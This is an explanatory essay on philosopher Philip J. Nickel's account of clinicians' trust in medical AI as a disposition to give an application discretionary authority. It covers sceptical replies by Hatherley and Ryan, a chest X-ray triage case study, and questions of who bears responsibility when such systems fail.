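# Philip J. Nickel's discretionary account of trust in medical AI

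## What was the dispute about trusting medical AI?

Philip J. Nickel is a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology who works on trust, consent and medical technology. Nickel (2022) claims in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* that a clinician trusts an AI application when she is disposed to let it settle questions that matter in practice, because she expects that it will settle them well and that it ought to. He uses "AI application" to mean the algorithm together with its interface and its place in clinical work. One of his examples is software that uses hospital records to estimate which patients are likely to need readmission. His account describes the trust of clinicians, and patients' trust in such software depends mainly on their trust in their physicians.

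The claim was contentious among philosophers, though it might not be elsewhere, since people often say they trust their cars. Most philosophers reserve "trust" for something narrower than confidence that a thing will work, and several had recently argued that this narrower sense does not apply to software.

### Trust and reliance

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley, then a doctoral student at Monash University, used two cases to distinguish trust from reliance. A thief called Stan has watched a wealthy homeowner, Jane, for a month. Every Monday she is out from nine in the morning until seven in the evening. Stan plans to break in next Monday, so he relies on her to keep to her habit. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and the same doctor has looked after him for fifteen years. When the pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will be able to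 help. Both men rely on someone, but Hatherley points out that it seems wrong to say that Stan trusts Jane in the way that Brendan trusts his doctor.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call what Brendan has and Stan lacks the "extra factor" and report no agreement on what it is. Russell Hardin thinks it is the belief that the other person takes my interests into account because they are mine. Annette Baier and Karen Jones emphasize goodwill. Other philosophers think it is a normative expectation, which is a belief about what someone ought to do. Stan has only a predictive expectation, a belief about what Jane will do, while Brendan has both kinds. Hatherley took this approach from an earlier chapter by Nickel and Krist Vaesen, so his scepticism about trust in AI and Nickel's later defence of it started from some of the same material.

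The usual test for telling trust from reliance is how people feel when they are let down. If the lift at work is out of order or the dog tears up the couch, the passenger or owner is disappointed. If a friend gives away a secret, the person who confided in them is betrayed. Mark Ryan, a philosopher then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, refines the test with a case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can count on him, and he could let them down, but he could not betray them if they know why he treats them well. The case matters for AI because the employer is human and has every capacity a sceptic could require for trust, yet his staff merely rely on him, because he has the wrong reasons for treating them well.

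### Cannot trust, should not trust

Sceptics raised two objections to trusting medical AI. The conceptual objection is that software is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, so people who claim to trust it are confused. The moral objection is that people should not trust software because doing so leads to harm. In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues (2022) tried to answer the two objections separately, which is sensible because one could be wrong even if the other is right.

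*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had called in 2019 for "trustworthy AI" and had included the technology itself, along with the people and organisations around it, among the things that should earn trust. Ryan divides trust into components. When A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. All of this can be true when B is an AI. But A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and A supposes that B acts from a certain kind of motive. Ryan argues that these last two components cannot apply to AI, whichever motive trust is taken to require.

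If the motive is goodwill, the one trusted must be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on her. Engineers can program a system to imitate an emotional reaction, but Ryan holds that nothing matters to such a system, so it cannot be moved in this way. If the motive is instead a commitment to do what one ought, the one trusted must understand what the other person expects and be free to refuse. Ryan's example is a friend whose secret is that he is holding a kidnapped politician in the basement. The one trusted must also be a fitting target of blame if she fails, and on Ryan's view AI cannot be responsible for anything. The remaining "rational" account treats trust as just calculating that the other party will perform. AI easily meets that condition, but Ryan replies that the sexist employer meets it too, which he takes to show that the account describes reliance rather than trust.

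Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. He accepts that people can trust the humans and companies behind a system. For example, he says eBay users trust the company and its staff but only rely on its algorithms.

His moral objection is that calling AI trustworthy credits it with a standing it does not have, which can let the people who built it avoid responsibility. He imagines a carmaker denying responsibility for a crash that its own driving software caused, on the ground that the car had decided for itself. The worry is fair, but it is less clear that talk of trust causes such evasion, and Nickel doubts that it does. Many people help design, install and maintain a medical system, and he thinks this ordinary fact of organisations explains gaps in responsibility better than any user's attitude does.

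The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. She held that trust is appropriate only between peers, and that humans and AI are not peers. She also held that society should aim for something better than trust, by making designers so accountable that nobody needs it. Nickel replies that accountability can support trust instead of replacing it. For example, a passenger may get calmly into a driverless car partly because she knows that the manufacturer will be held accountable for a crash.

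Hatherley applies the conceptual objection to medicine. He argues that AI has no goodwill toward a patient and no motives, so it cannot be motivated to serve her interests. Trust also creates obligations, at least when it is welcome and the trusted person is competent, but AI cannot have obligations. If a system misses a disease and the patient dies avoidably, it would be odd to blame the system rather than its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise in the east, and he recommends that the Commission's experts speak of "reliable AI" instead.

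The comparison with the sun works better for motives than for obligations. A hospital buys software for a purpose and can complain when the software does not serve it, whereas nobody put the sun there for a purpose. Nickel would build on that difference.

Hatherley's moral worry also differs from Ryan's. Hatherley feared what would happen to trust between patients and doctors if software came to outperform doctors at their central tasks. Nickel observes that this fear hardly depends on whether anyone can trust AI, since very reliable software could displace doctors whether or not its users' attitude toward it counts as trust.

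Jakob Mainz of Aarhus University (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley that people mostly care whether the outputs are accurate and consistent, and that complaining that medical AI is not trustworthy is like complaining that a beloved vintage sports car does not love you back. He also denies that trust creates obligations by itself. In his example, a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. He refuses it and trusts his clinician, who shares his faith, not to tell his wife that the option exists. The clinician stays silent and the patient dies. If trust creates obligations, the clinician was obligated to keep quiet, which Mainz finds very hard to accept. A defender of Hatherley could answer that the obligation was real but that saving the patient's life outweighed it. Still, the example is awkward for anyone who thinks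 trust alone creates duties.

### Simple trust

The first defence Nickel discusses is a reply to Hatherley by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues. They objected that he had begged the question, because starting from trust between humans and then asking whether AI meets its conditions settles the answer in advance. They proposed a thinner notion, "simple trust", which requires nothing of the machine except that it can be relied on.

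Simple trust develops as a physician uses a system and notes how well it performs and where it goes wrong. After enough trials, she holds fairly stable beliefs about its accuracy and typical errors. On this account, she trusts the system once she relies on it without updating those beliefs and is no longer inclined to spend time or effort on checking. Simple trust therefore concerns how she acts and does not require her to judge the system trustworthy. Ferrario and colleagues use a separate term, "paradigmatic trust", for cases in which she also makes that judgment.

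Ferrario and colleagues' account of simple trust avoids treating software as a person, and it describes something that plainly happens on wards, but Nickel thought it left out too much. He argues that if trust is a disposition not to check, it looks like an attitude the clinician takes toward herself and her use of time and attention. She has no normative expectations of the system, so if her trust turns out to be unwise, she has only herself to blame. But if the system's suppliers had falsely advertised it as reliable for that task, the blame might belong with them, and simple trust doesn't explain why. Ferrario and colleagues do allow that a physician may have emotional or moral grounds for trusting, but Nickel argues that on their account the trust would be complete without them.

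In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) returns to the example of the thief. Suppose that Stan has seen enough and stops monitoring Jane, but still counts on her to be out on Monday. By the definition of simple trust, he has begun to trust her. Hatherley thinks this is plainly false, because Stan's expectation is still purely predictive. The objection is strong because the absence of monitoring was meant to distinguish trust from reliance. Durán and Pozzi raise a milder version, asking why reliance should need constant monitoring in the first place. Someone who has taken the same lift to work for years no longer thinks about the cable, but she still relies on it.

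Hatherley is less convincing on the charge of begging the question. He appeals to prototype theory, the view that people sort things into a category by how closely they resemble its best examples. In a study of the word "lie", Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found that people judged cases by their closeness to a typical lie. Deceiving a spouse to hide an affair is a more typical lie than deceiving a spouse to plan a surprise party. Hatherley argues that trust between people is the typical case of trust, so AI should be measured against it. This justifies the comparison, but it doesn't settle how different from the typical case something can be and still count as trust. Hatherley himself grants that concepts can stretch. He thinks AI is too different to count, but that judgment does not follow from prototype theory.

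Some writers still accept simple trust as a description of trust, though they don't recommend it. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) adopt the definition, on which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while checking it less. They therefore argue that medical schools should not teach trust in algorithms at all, even "calibrated" trust. Schools should instead teach calibrated reliance, in which the clinician keeps asking whether this output holds for this patient. They cite a sepsis warning model, in use at hundreds of American hospitals, that missed 67 percent of septic patients when outside researchers tested it.

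### The task Nickel set himself

Starke and colleagues avoid such a thin notion by arguing that AI carries the intentions of its makers. They use Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key. After opening the front door, a tenant can get the key back only by pushing it through the lock to the other side and locking the door behind her. The key thus helps make people lock up, and in that weak sense it is an agent. Hatherley replies that a carpenter may build a table to impress his family without the table having any wish to impress them.

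Nickel had already considered both options. In *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?*, Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010) sorted theories of trust by whether they attribute motives to the trusted party. They argued that theories that attribute no motives do not differ in principle from an engineer's judgment that something is reliable. They applied theories that do attribute motives to the most promising candidates, intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems made up of people and machines, and found that the theories did not carry over in any straightforward way. They concluded that any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ greatly from trust between people. They thus conceded much of what Ryan and Hatherley would argue ten years later, though a notion that differs from interpersonal trust might still amount to more than reliability.

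Nickel takes up that possibility in his 2022 article. He does not try to show that AI meets the conditions for trust between people, and he agrees with Ryan that some people's attitudes to AI wrongly treat it as human. But he denies that trusting AI requires treating it as human. Philosophers already speak of trust in oneself, in animals and in institutions, and of an infant's trust in its parents, and no single set of conditions covers them all. People use these notions because they help explain something. With medical AI, the fact to be explained is that the people who build and install these systems ask clinicians to trust them, and seem to take on commitments by asking. Nickel wanted a notion of trust that accounts for those commitments and keeps the clinician's belief about what the system ought to do, without requiring goodwill or a conscience from the software.

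## What does it mean to give an AI application discretionary authority?

Nickel defines a clinician's trust in an AI application as a disposition to give it discretionary authority, based on her predictive and normative expectations of the application.

Discretionary authority is limited authority to settle a question that no rule answers in advance. Someone gives it to a person or thing over a particular matter. In medical AI, a clinician gives it to an AI application over a medical question, such as whether a patient is likely to return to hospital within thirty days. A doctor can therefore trust readmission software about readmissions without trusting it about anything else. She trusts the whole application, not just the algorithm, because the same algorithm might do well in one hospital and badly in another with a different interface or different routines.

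The authority need not be total. Nickel imagines a clinician who has to decide whether a fragile patient should get a certain intervention. She used to decide from a few readily available data points and her own observations. Then her hospital adopts a system that computes a colour-coded risk score from the patient's chart and biomarkers, and now she decides largely by the score. She may still be free to overrule it, but Nickel notes that such a score can strongly influence which judgements seem reasonable to her and her institution.

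In a footnote, Nickel explains why trust needs both the authority and the expectations. Suppose a doctor alone on a night shift has nobody to read a scan, so she relies on software that she thinks is poor. She gives it authority only because she has no better option, and on Nickel's view this is not trust. Now suppose a surgeon is sure that the readmission software works and that it ought to, but has no use for it or has another method that is just as good. She has the expectations but gives the software no authority, so she does not trust it either. The authority also has to rest on the expectations, so a doctor who thinks well of the software but follows it only because her manager insists does not trust it by this definition.

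### Questions that rules leave open

Nickel takes his idea of discretion from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart wrote his essay *Discretion* (2013) for a Harvard faculty seminar in 1956, but it remained unpublished until Geoffrey Shaw found a copy in the law school's archives. In *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Shaw places Hart's notion of discretion midway between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule.

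In *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, Dajović recounts some of Hart's examples from social life. A guest who takes a martini instead of a sherry because she prefers martinis is choosing, but not exercising discretion. Nor is someone who stands for the national anthem, since a clear rule requires him to stand. A young hostess giving her first dinner party does exercise discretion when she decides whether to put out the old silver knives, which suit the tablecloth and the glasses but are heavy. She can list the considerations, but she has no rule for weighing them. For Hart, a decision calls for discretion when no principle stated beforehand determines the answer, even if the factors can be identified.

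Hart thought any legal system would face such questions. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and do not know exactly what they will want when an unforeseen case arises. The same is true of medicine. A discharge guideline cannot list every combination of illness and home circumstances. If sending a patient home early would free a bed but raise her risk of readmission, the guideline may not settle which matters more.

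Hart's notion doesn't fit software perfectly, because he treated discretion as close to practical wisdom and expected whoever exercised it to weigh the relevant factors conscientiously, which software does not do. Nickel mainly needs two parts of Hart's idea, that a question is open and that someone or something has been given the authority to settle it. He also allows that the people behind an application may be exercising the discretion through it.

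Nickel borrows an image from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut. The ring is made of rules and evidence, and the hole is the space where they give no definite answer and professionals normally use their judgement. Nickel thinks hospitals can use AI there too, to pick up finer evidence or to make decisions more consistent between departments. He adds in a footnote that Dworkin meant the image as a caricature of the legal positivists' view of discretion. Dworkin himself thought the space was full of principles and policies, which call for judgement. This caveat helps Nickel, because if the hole were empty, every answer would be equally good and a clinician could hardly expect an application to answer well.

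Nickel takes several practical grounds for giving an AI application discretion from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The choice may be arbitrary, as when the evidence shows neither of two treatments to be worse and someone just has to settle on one. It may be a matter of convention, as when several clinicians would benefit from adopting one standard approach. Or the clinicians may face a coordination problem such as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off if each person does what is best for herself. For example, each doctor might have reason to give her own patient the most powerful antibiotic, although all patients lose as bacteria become resistant. In these cases the clinician wants the application to be consistent, and it needs no special insight. In other cases she has an epistemic ground, because the application makes fewer errors than she does and its judgements vary less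 from case to case.

### What a machine ought to do

Nickel begins with function to explain how someone can hold a normative expectation about a machine, even though a machine cannot recognise a duty. Software that a hospital uses to support discharge decisions is there to predict readmission or death, so a physician can reasonably expect it to do a decent job of that. Nickel quotes Krist Vaesen, who writes that an artefact's function "tells us what an artefact ought to do".

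The difference from prediction is clearest when the software fails. Suppose a physician learns that it has been giving wrong estimates for a month. She no longer predicts that tomorrow's estimates will be right, but she still thinks they ought to be, so she regards the software as faulty and complains.

Many medical applications also present something as true. A risk score or a labelled scan resembles an assertion, and philosophers widely hold that assertion has norms that commit the speaker to the truth of what they say, or at least to having good grounds for it. Nickel suggests that clinicians apply the same norms to what appears on the screen. He cites research by Markus Kneer in which people judged the competence and dishonesty of artificial speech much as they did for human speech. People still distinguish between the two, since in another study he cites, slow responses undermined trust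 in predictions from algorithms but not in predictions from people.

Nickel thinks the same points hold for someone who prefers to regard an AI application as an instrument. An instrument's reading can be wrong, and the user can still be entitled to a correct one. This concession makes the account easier to accept, but it also treats AI as more like ordinary instruments, which makes it harder for Nickel to explain why nobody trusts a thermometer.

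### Why call it trust?

Nickel gives two arguments for his account.

One argument for the discretionary account is that it best explains how AI practitioners describe their work and what they commit themselves to. Practitioners openly try to win trust. Siau and Wang, in an article for programmers and technology managers, advise that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people begin to trust it. Nickel calls the use of such cues "inviting trust". A supplier who invites a clinician to let an application settle a medical question, and encourages her to think it should do so well, gives her grounds for complaint if it does not. Simple trust does not explain that complaint. A sceptic could reply that ordinary duties about safety and honest advertising explain it well enough without appealing to trust. Nickel therefore needs the transfer of authority to add something to those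 duties, and he holds that it does, because the clinician has given up a decision that used to be hers.

Nickel also argues that a sensible clinician could have the attitude his account describes. She needs to think only that the software is there to answer a certain question, that it answers it well, and that she may reasonably go by its answer. She does not have to believe that it cares about her patients. This is a persuasive reply to the charge that trust in AI always treats a machine as a person. It is not evidence that clinicians commonly have this attitude, and Nickel admits that persuading physicians to accept such authority may be difficult.

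### A scan that no radiologist reads

A system for reading chest X-rays shows what the transfer of authority can look like. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes software that separates scans without signs of disease from those that may show disease. The software produces a complete report for each scan it classes as normal, and no radiologist looks at the image. The remaining scans go to a radiologist as usual.

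Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, tested the software, ChestLink, on about 10,000 scans from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. They worked with its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which employed one of them. The software flagged 99.8 percent of abnormal scans (its sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 36.4 percent of normal ones (its specificity). Specificity was low because Oxipit had tuned the software to miss as few abnormalities as possible, which meant sending many normal scans to radiologists.

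To see what these rates mean for a clinic, assume that 300 of every 1,000 scans are abnormal. This figure makes the arithmetic easy, but in Oulu about 52 percent were abnormal.

| | Reported automatically | Sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 700 normal scans | about 255 | about 445 |
| 300 abnormal scans | fewer than 1 | more than 299 |

The software clears 36.4 percent of the 700 normal scans, or about 255, so radiologists have about a quarter fewer scans to read. It misses 0.2 percent of the 300 abnormal ones, which is about three misses in every 5,000 scans overall. With Oulu's actual proportion of abnormal scans, the software would clear about 177 normal scans in every 1,000 and miss about one abnormal scan.

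The clinic lets the software decide only that a scan can go without a radiologist's attention. When the software flags a scan, a radiologist still has to decide whether it is abnormal, and in Oulu more than a third of the flagged scans were not. Doctors still diagnose and treat patients. The software reports only on adults X-rayed upright from the back, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues suggest that a clinician could still ask for a radiologist's report.

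The way the test counted errors shows that the question is also open in Hart's sense. The software had cleared 156 scans in which the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. Two radiologists looked at these again and agreed that 147 showed nothing significant. The dismissed findings included healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lining around the lungs. The other nine scans counted as misses, including four with slightly enlarged hearts and one with a small collection of fluid. If all 156 had counted, the sensitivity would have been about 97 percent, and the imaginary clinic would miss about nine abnormal scans in every 1,000.

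The two radiologists may well have been right, since the purpose of a chest X-ray in primary care is to rule out treatable disease. But they had to judge what was significant, much as Hart's hostess had to judge which knives to use. A clinic that accepts the software's reports also accepts a particular standard of what is significant. The test could also have missed abnormalities, because nobody re-read the scans that both the software and the original radiologist had judged normal, and the researchers had no CT scans or follow-up to show what either had overlooked.

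It is less clear who trusts the application. Radiologists used to answer the question a scan was ordered to settle, but now the doctor who ordered it receives the software's report. If she acts on the report because she expects it to be right and thinks it ought to be, she trusts the system in Nickel's sense. If her hospital installed the system and she cannot get a radiologist to look at the scan, she may have no real alternative, in which case acting on the report does not show that she trusts the system.

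### What the expert panel agreed

The chest X-ray system was one of five cases that Starke and Gille's panel of 18 experts considered after a workshop in Lausanne in 2022. The panel included philosophers, physicians and computer scientists, and also Andrea Ferrario, who had proposed simple trust. Its members agreed on a minimal definition, in which trusting AI in health care means giving a system "discretionary power" over a specific task. Starke and colleagues cite Nickel's 2022 paper for this definition, along with an article of the same year by Georg Starke and Marcello Ienca, who both helped to organise the workshop. So the panel took its definition at least partly from Nickel.

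The panel's definition also requires less than Nickel's. The experts thought that people trust in anticipation of a benefit, which is roughly a predictive expectation, and that trusting leaves them open to betrayal. But the definition does not require the clinician to think that the system ought to perform well, and Nickel uses that requirement to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

The agreement is useful evidence that people from different fields can work with the idea of discretion. It is weak evidence against sceptics such as Ryan and Hatherley, because the organisers recruited people who already worked on trust in medical AI. The panel acknowledged that this biased it toward seeing trust as useful and meaningful in this area. In addition, 16 of its 18 members were based in Europe.

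### Pencil sharpeners, thermometers and calculators

Hatherley objects that the normative expectations in Nickel's account are too weak to produce trust. Someone who uses an automatic pencil sharpener expects it to sharpen the pencil and thinks it ought to, but nobody would say that she trusts it. He argues that if a sharpener's function does not make it an appropriate object of trust, neither does the function of medical software.

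Nickel's paper appeared before this objection, so the reply given here is inferred from his definition and is not one he published. Normative expectations are only half of that definition, and the other half is discretionary authority. A sharpener does a job but does not settle an open question, so its user has given it no such authority. Hatherley's example shows that normative expectations are not enough for trust, which Nickel had already said in his footnote.

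A calculator is a better test because it does answer questions. A nurse may use one to work out an infusion rate, and a wrong answer could kill the patient. But the rules of arithmetic determine the answer, so nothing is left to the calculator's discretion. On Nickel's account, the nurse relies on the calculator without trusting it, which seems right.

Thermometers are a harder case for Nickel's account. A doctor cannot work out her patient's temperature from a rule stated beforehand. A thermometer gives her a reading that is presented as true and ought to be accurate, and she may start treatment because of it. Nickel allows authority over factual questions and says that his points also hold for instruments. Taken at face value, his account seems to imply that she trusts the thermometer.

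The best solution is probably to interpret "open question" more strictly, as a question that calls for judgement because there is no agreed procedure for answering it. There are agreed procedures for taking a temperature and for checking a thermometer against a standard, though the doctor still has to judge what the reading means for the patient. There is no such procedure for deciding whether a shadow on a scan is significant. The stricter interpretation excludes thermometers, but it also excludes AI that only measures things, such as the width of a heart on a scan, however sophisticated the AI is. Nickel would have to narrow what he says about factual questions. That seems acceptable, since trust would then depend on the question a clinician hands over and not on how advanced the device is.

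Hatherley's remarks on thermometers fit this reading. In his 2020 paper he wrote that if AI became just another tool, like a stethoscope or a thermometer, patients would rely on its accuracy but trust the physician who interpreted its output. No physician interprets the images that the chest X-ray system clears, so by his standard the system is more than another thermometer. He would conclude, however, that trust has been lost rather than transferred to the software.

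Another difficulty is that a trained model is itself a kind of rule. If it always gives the same answer for the same scan, the hospital has arguably replaced discretion with a rule instead of handing discretion to the model. Nickel could reply that a question is open if clinicians have no rule for it that they can state and apply themselves. A doctor can add up a ten-item checklist and see exactly how it reaches its total, but she cannot do this with a neural network that reads scans. On this view, openness is a matter of degree, and simple risk scores are borderline cases.

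Hatherley could accept all of this and still deny that the clinician trusts the software. He would say that its failure can disappoint her but not betray her, even when it settles an open question. Nickel does not claim that software can betray anyone, so his case depends on whether its failure can still mean that somebody has wronged her.

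## Who is being trusted, and who owes what to whom?

Nickel holds that when an AI application fails a clinician who trusted it, the people behind it may have wronged her. He writes that once a colour-coded risk score has taken over a clinician's judgement about a frail patient, the application becomes "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation".

A medical AI application is the object of an obligation in the same sense as a boiler in a rented flat. The landlord owes it to the tenant to keep the boiler working, and the boiler itself owes nothing. In the hospital, the obligation falls on AI practitioners, the professionals who design, deploy and maintain the application. They must ensure that its score answers the clinician's question without undercutting fairness, the patient's well-being, efficiency or transparency. They owe this to the clinician because the application took over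 discretion that was hers.

Nickel says elsewhere in the paper that practitioners owe due care to both the clinician and the patient, whom a bad score would hurt. But in his view, the duty to the clinician separates trust from the general duties that come with any new care technology. Suppose a fault makes the scores meaningless for a month but, by luck, no patient is harmed. The patients can complain that somebody exposed them to a risk. The clinician has a separate complaint, that others encouraged her to use meaningless numbers for decisions she made in her own name.

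The duty is harder to explain when a clinician has no choice. Nickel says that a clinician transfers her discretion "in an act of trust", but one who thinks poorly of the score and follows it on her manager's orders performs no such act. On a strict reading of the account, practitioners would owe her only the general duties, although she has lost the same discretion and had less say. Nickel could avoid this result by appealing to his claim that practitioners take on moral commitments when they knowingly place an application that answers clinicians' questions into a working context. They would then owe the reluctant clinician as much as the willing one. But the duty would come from what practitioners do, whether or not anyone trusts them, and this weakens his claim that only a robust notion of trust can explain it.

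Kelp and Simion (2025) reject the assumption that AI cannot have obligations. They argue that AI systems have functions and that functions bring norms. Nickel also starts from the function of an AI system, but concludes only that it determines what the score ought to do and that certain people owe it to the clinician to make sure it does. His account fits better with what happens after a failure, because a hospital can repair or withdraw faulty software but can ask only people for an explanation or compensation.

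### Trusting people through a machine

If practitioners bear the duty, perhaps they are the ones the clinician really trusts. The philosopher Margit Sutrop had argued that trust in AI is nothing more than trust in the people and institutions responsible for it. Nickel calls this the reductive view and sketches a version in which trust in AI exists and helps explain what clinicians do, but one can translate its moral content into claims about people and institutions.

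The translation starts from the clinician's attitude to the score. She expects it to be right, thinks it ought to be, and lets it settle her question. She also thinks she is entitled to a decent answer. The software cannot owe her one, so her claim must be on the people who designed and installed the application, since they put it on the ward knowing that clinicians would rely on it. "I trust this score" then morally implies that these people owe it to her to make the score worthy of the authority she gives it. She trusts them through the application, which they also use to invite her trust.

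Nickel raises two difficulties for this view. The clinician has usually never met the practitioners and could not name them, and they know nothing about her or the decisions she faces. Some theorists of trust, including Russell Hardin and Carolyn McLeod, see a problem here, because the trusted person cannot take this particular reliance into account and the person trusting knows nothing specific about the trusted person's motives. Nickel replies with the case of someone quarantined at home who orders many things online. She never sees the couriers, cannot tell their voices apart over the intercom, and does not know whether one person or several deliver to her building. She still comes to trust whoever brings the parcels, and Nickel considers this real trust between people.

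The couriers show that trust does not require acquaintance. However, a courier brings a parcel addressed to someone, so each delivery is something that a person does for that recipient. The developer of a risk score, by contrast, may have finished work years before the patient fell ill. This gap resembles Nickel's other difficulty, which is that the clinician accepts the application's output rather than any practitioner's word. Her opinion of the application can also differ from her opinion of the practitioners, because good practitioners might build a bad application, or vice versa.

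Nickel answers that her attitudes have two objects. The direct object is the application, which she expects to perform and to which she gives discretion. The indirect object is the practitioners, who have the duty to see that her expectations are met. Nickel compares her to a listener who has never seen or heard a composer, and may not know the composer's name, but judges the composer through the music. The composer, in turn, has expectations about audiences and performances.

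He admits that the analogy is imperfect. It shows how an attitude can reach a person through a piece of work, but it does not explain the duty, since a composer who writes a dull symphony has not wronged the audience. Listeners can also hear whether the music is any good, whereas a clinician cannot judge a risk score from one patient. If a patient given a 30 percent chance of readmission stays well at home, the estimate may still have been right. The clinician therefore needs evidence from many patients before judging the practitioners by their work.

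Nickel had worked on this idea before in *Trust in engineering*, which described the public's trust in engineers as "linear but indirect". It runs from the user to the technology and from there to the engineers, who "stand behind" what they build. People often notice this trust only when it breaks down. After a bridge under construction at Quebec collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, much of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper. He had extended a known type of design beyond its earlier use without enough testing, and was out of touch with the people on site who saw the structure straining. In more recent cases, such as Volkswagen's emissions scandal, people have distrusted companies and regulators as well as engineers. Nickel concludes that an array of people and institutions now stands behind a technology.

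In that chapter he did not think that standing behind a machine was enough to make reliance on it trust. He compared engineers to the director and author of a play, who are off stage but take most of the criticism, and then raised two problems. First, users do not rely on engineers for the machine's particular performances, a difficulty that returned in the 2022 paper. Second, engineers also stand behind buses, bridges and bannisters, so the indirect view gives no reason to single out automation. He thought the case for trust became plausible only in combination with other facts, such as social cues in the design and the machine's ability to represent things correctly or incorrectly. Discretionary authority gives him a better answer to the second problem, because a bannister has people behind it but does not settle an open question for anyone.

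### Is it still trust in AI?

In his thesis, Hatherley treats Nickel's account as a version of the reductive view, arguing that discretionary trust is just trust in developers together with mere reliance on a machine. Nickel had anticipated this objection, saying that translating claims about trust in AI into claims about trust in its developers does not deny that trust in AI exists. Hatherley replies that there is no difference between the two, because anyone who accepts the translation accepts that so-called trust in AI is simply trust in its developers.

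This overstates Nickel's commitment. He says he leaves open whether trust in AI reduces to trust in people, and he sketches the reductive view to keep it available. Hatherley's objection is still worth answering in conditional form: if the reductive view is true, does anyone trust the software?

Restating a claim in other terms need not eliminate what the claim describes. If "the bank owes me money" is restated as claims about what certain people must do under certain laws, the bank still owes the money. Nickel also translates only the moral content of trust in AI. The clinician still has expectations about the score and still lets it settle her question. Hatherley would call what remains reliance, because he thinks expectations based on function are too weak for trust, as with the pencil sharpener.

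Much of the remaining disagreement is verbal. Nickel and Hatherley both accept that software has no motives or duties, that clinicians can reasonably rely on it, and that they can trust the people who make it. They disagree about whether the clinician's attitude to the software counts as trust, and there is no agreed definition to settle this. Nickel called trust an "ambiguous and contested concept" in *Being Pragmatic about Trust* (2017), and in his 2022 paper he lets the choice of definition depend partly on what it helps to explain. *Keep Trusting* contains a proposal that might satisfy both sides by treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. Hatherley could then keep his conditions for trust between people, and Nickel could keep his for trust in AI.

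The dispute matters for how suppliers and hospitals should talk about medical AI. Nickel sees nothing wrong in principle with describing an application in the language of trust, or with designing an interface that invites trust, as long as practitioners accept the commitments that follow. Hatherley wants people to stop talking this way because he thinks it blurs responsibility. Ryan had made a similar complaint about AI in general, and Hatherley adds reasons specific to medicine. Medical AI already spreads responsibility over many people, and with some automated monitoring nobody may have enough control to answer for what the system does. Clinicians may also be tempted to use a system as a "moral buffer" that distances them from their own decisions. Speaking of trust in the system then implies that it has motives or duties, which makes it easier for the people involved to deny responsibility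 for harm. Hatherley expects patients to be reluctant to trust clinicians they see as unaccountable.

Nickel thinks that talk of trust can have the opposite effect. A practitioner who invites a clinician's trust takes on a commitment to her, and calling it an invitation draws attention to whoever made it. Neither philosopher offers evidence of how such talk changes whom people blame, and the effect may well depend on the wording. Nickel's account favours wording like "we ask you to trust this score", which refers to someone who could be responsible, over "this AI is trustworthy", which does not. His account is less useful against moral buffers, because it deals much less with what the clinician still owes her patient after handing over the question than with what practitioners owe her.

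### Who sets the threshold?

It is also unclear who exercises the discretion. If a trained model is a kind of rule, the discretion may lie with the people who decided what it should predict and how it should present the result. In *Trust, discretion, and AI*, a talk at the University of British Columbia, Nickel asked when deploying an application reduces professionals' discretion and when it is itself an exercise of discretion by AI practitioners.

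Suppose a hospital discharges 500 patients a week and has enough nurses to phone 100 of them. A model estimates each patient's chance of readmission, putting 100 patients at 20 percent or more and another 75 between 15 and 20 percent. If the hospital shows scores in red from 20 percent upward, a patient at 18 percent gets no red flag and probably no call. If it starts at 15 percent, she gets the flag, but the nurses have 175 flagged patients and time to call only 100. Her score is the same either way. Whoever chose the threshold had to weigh her needs against the nurses' time, without a rule that settled where to set it.

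That person exercised discretion in Hart's sense, but in advance and for every patient at once. Oxipit did something similar when it tuned its chest X-ray software. The choice of what to predict can matter even more. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that an algorithm widely used in American hospitals referred Black patients for extra care less often than equally ill white patients. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for need, but hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. A doctor who followed its scores was accepting the developers' decision to predict cost, probably without knowing it.

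These cases support the reductive view, because they show how practitioners can exercise discretion through an application without meeting its users. They also support Hatherley, because if people made the choices that matter, it is natural to say that the clinician has given her discretion to them and that the software only carries out their decisions. The hospital's managers, rather than the developers, might have set the threshold. If the clinicians on the ward set it themselves, they have arguably handed over much less discretion.

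Developers choose a model's target, data and threshold, but training sets its internal weights. Nobody decides, for example, that a certain combination of blood results should add four points to a patient's score. Durán and Pozzi make a related objection to Sutrop's view and extend it to Nickel's. They argue that because many AI systems learn and adapt, it is not always clear how far their makers could have foreseen a failure that a user experiences as a breach of trust.

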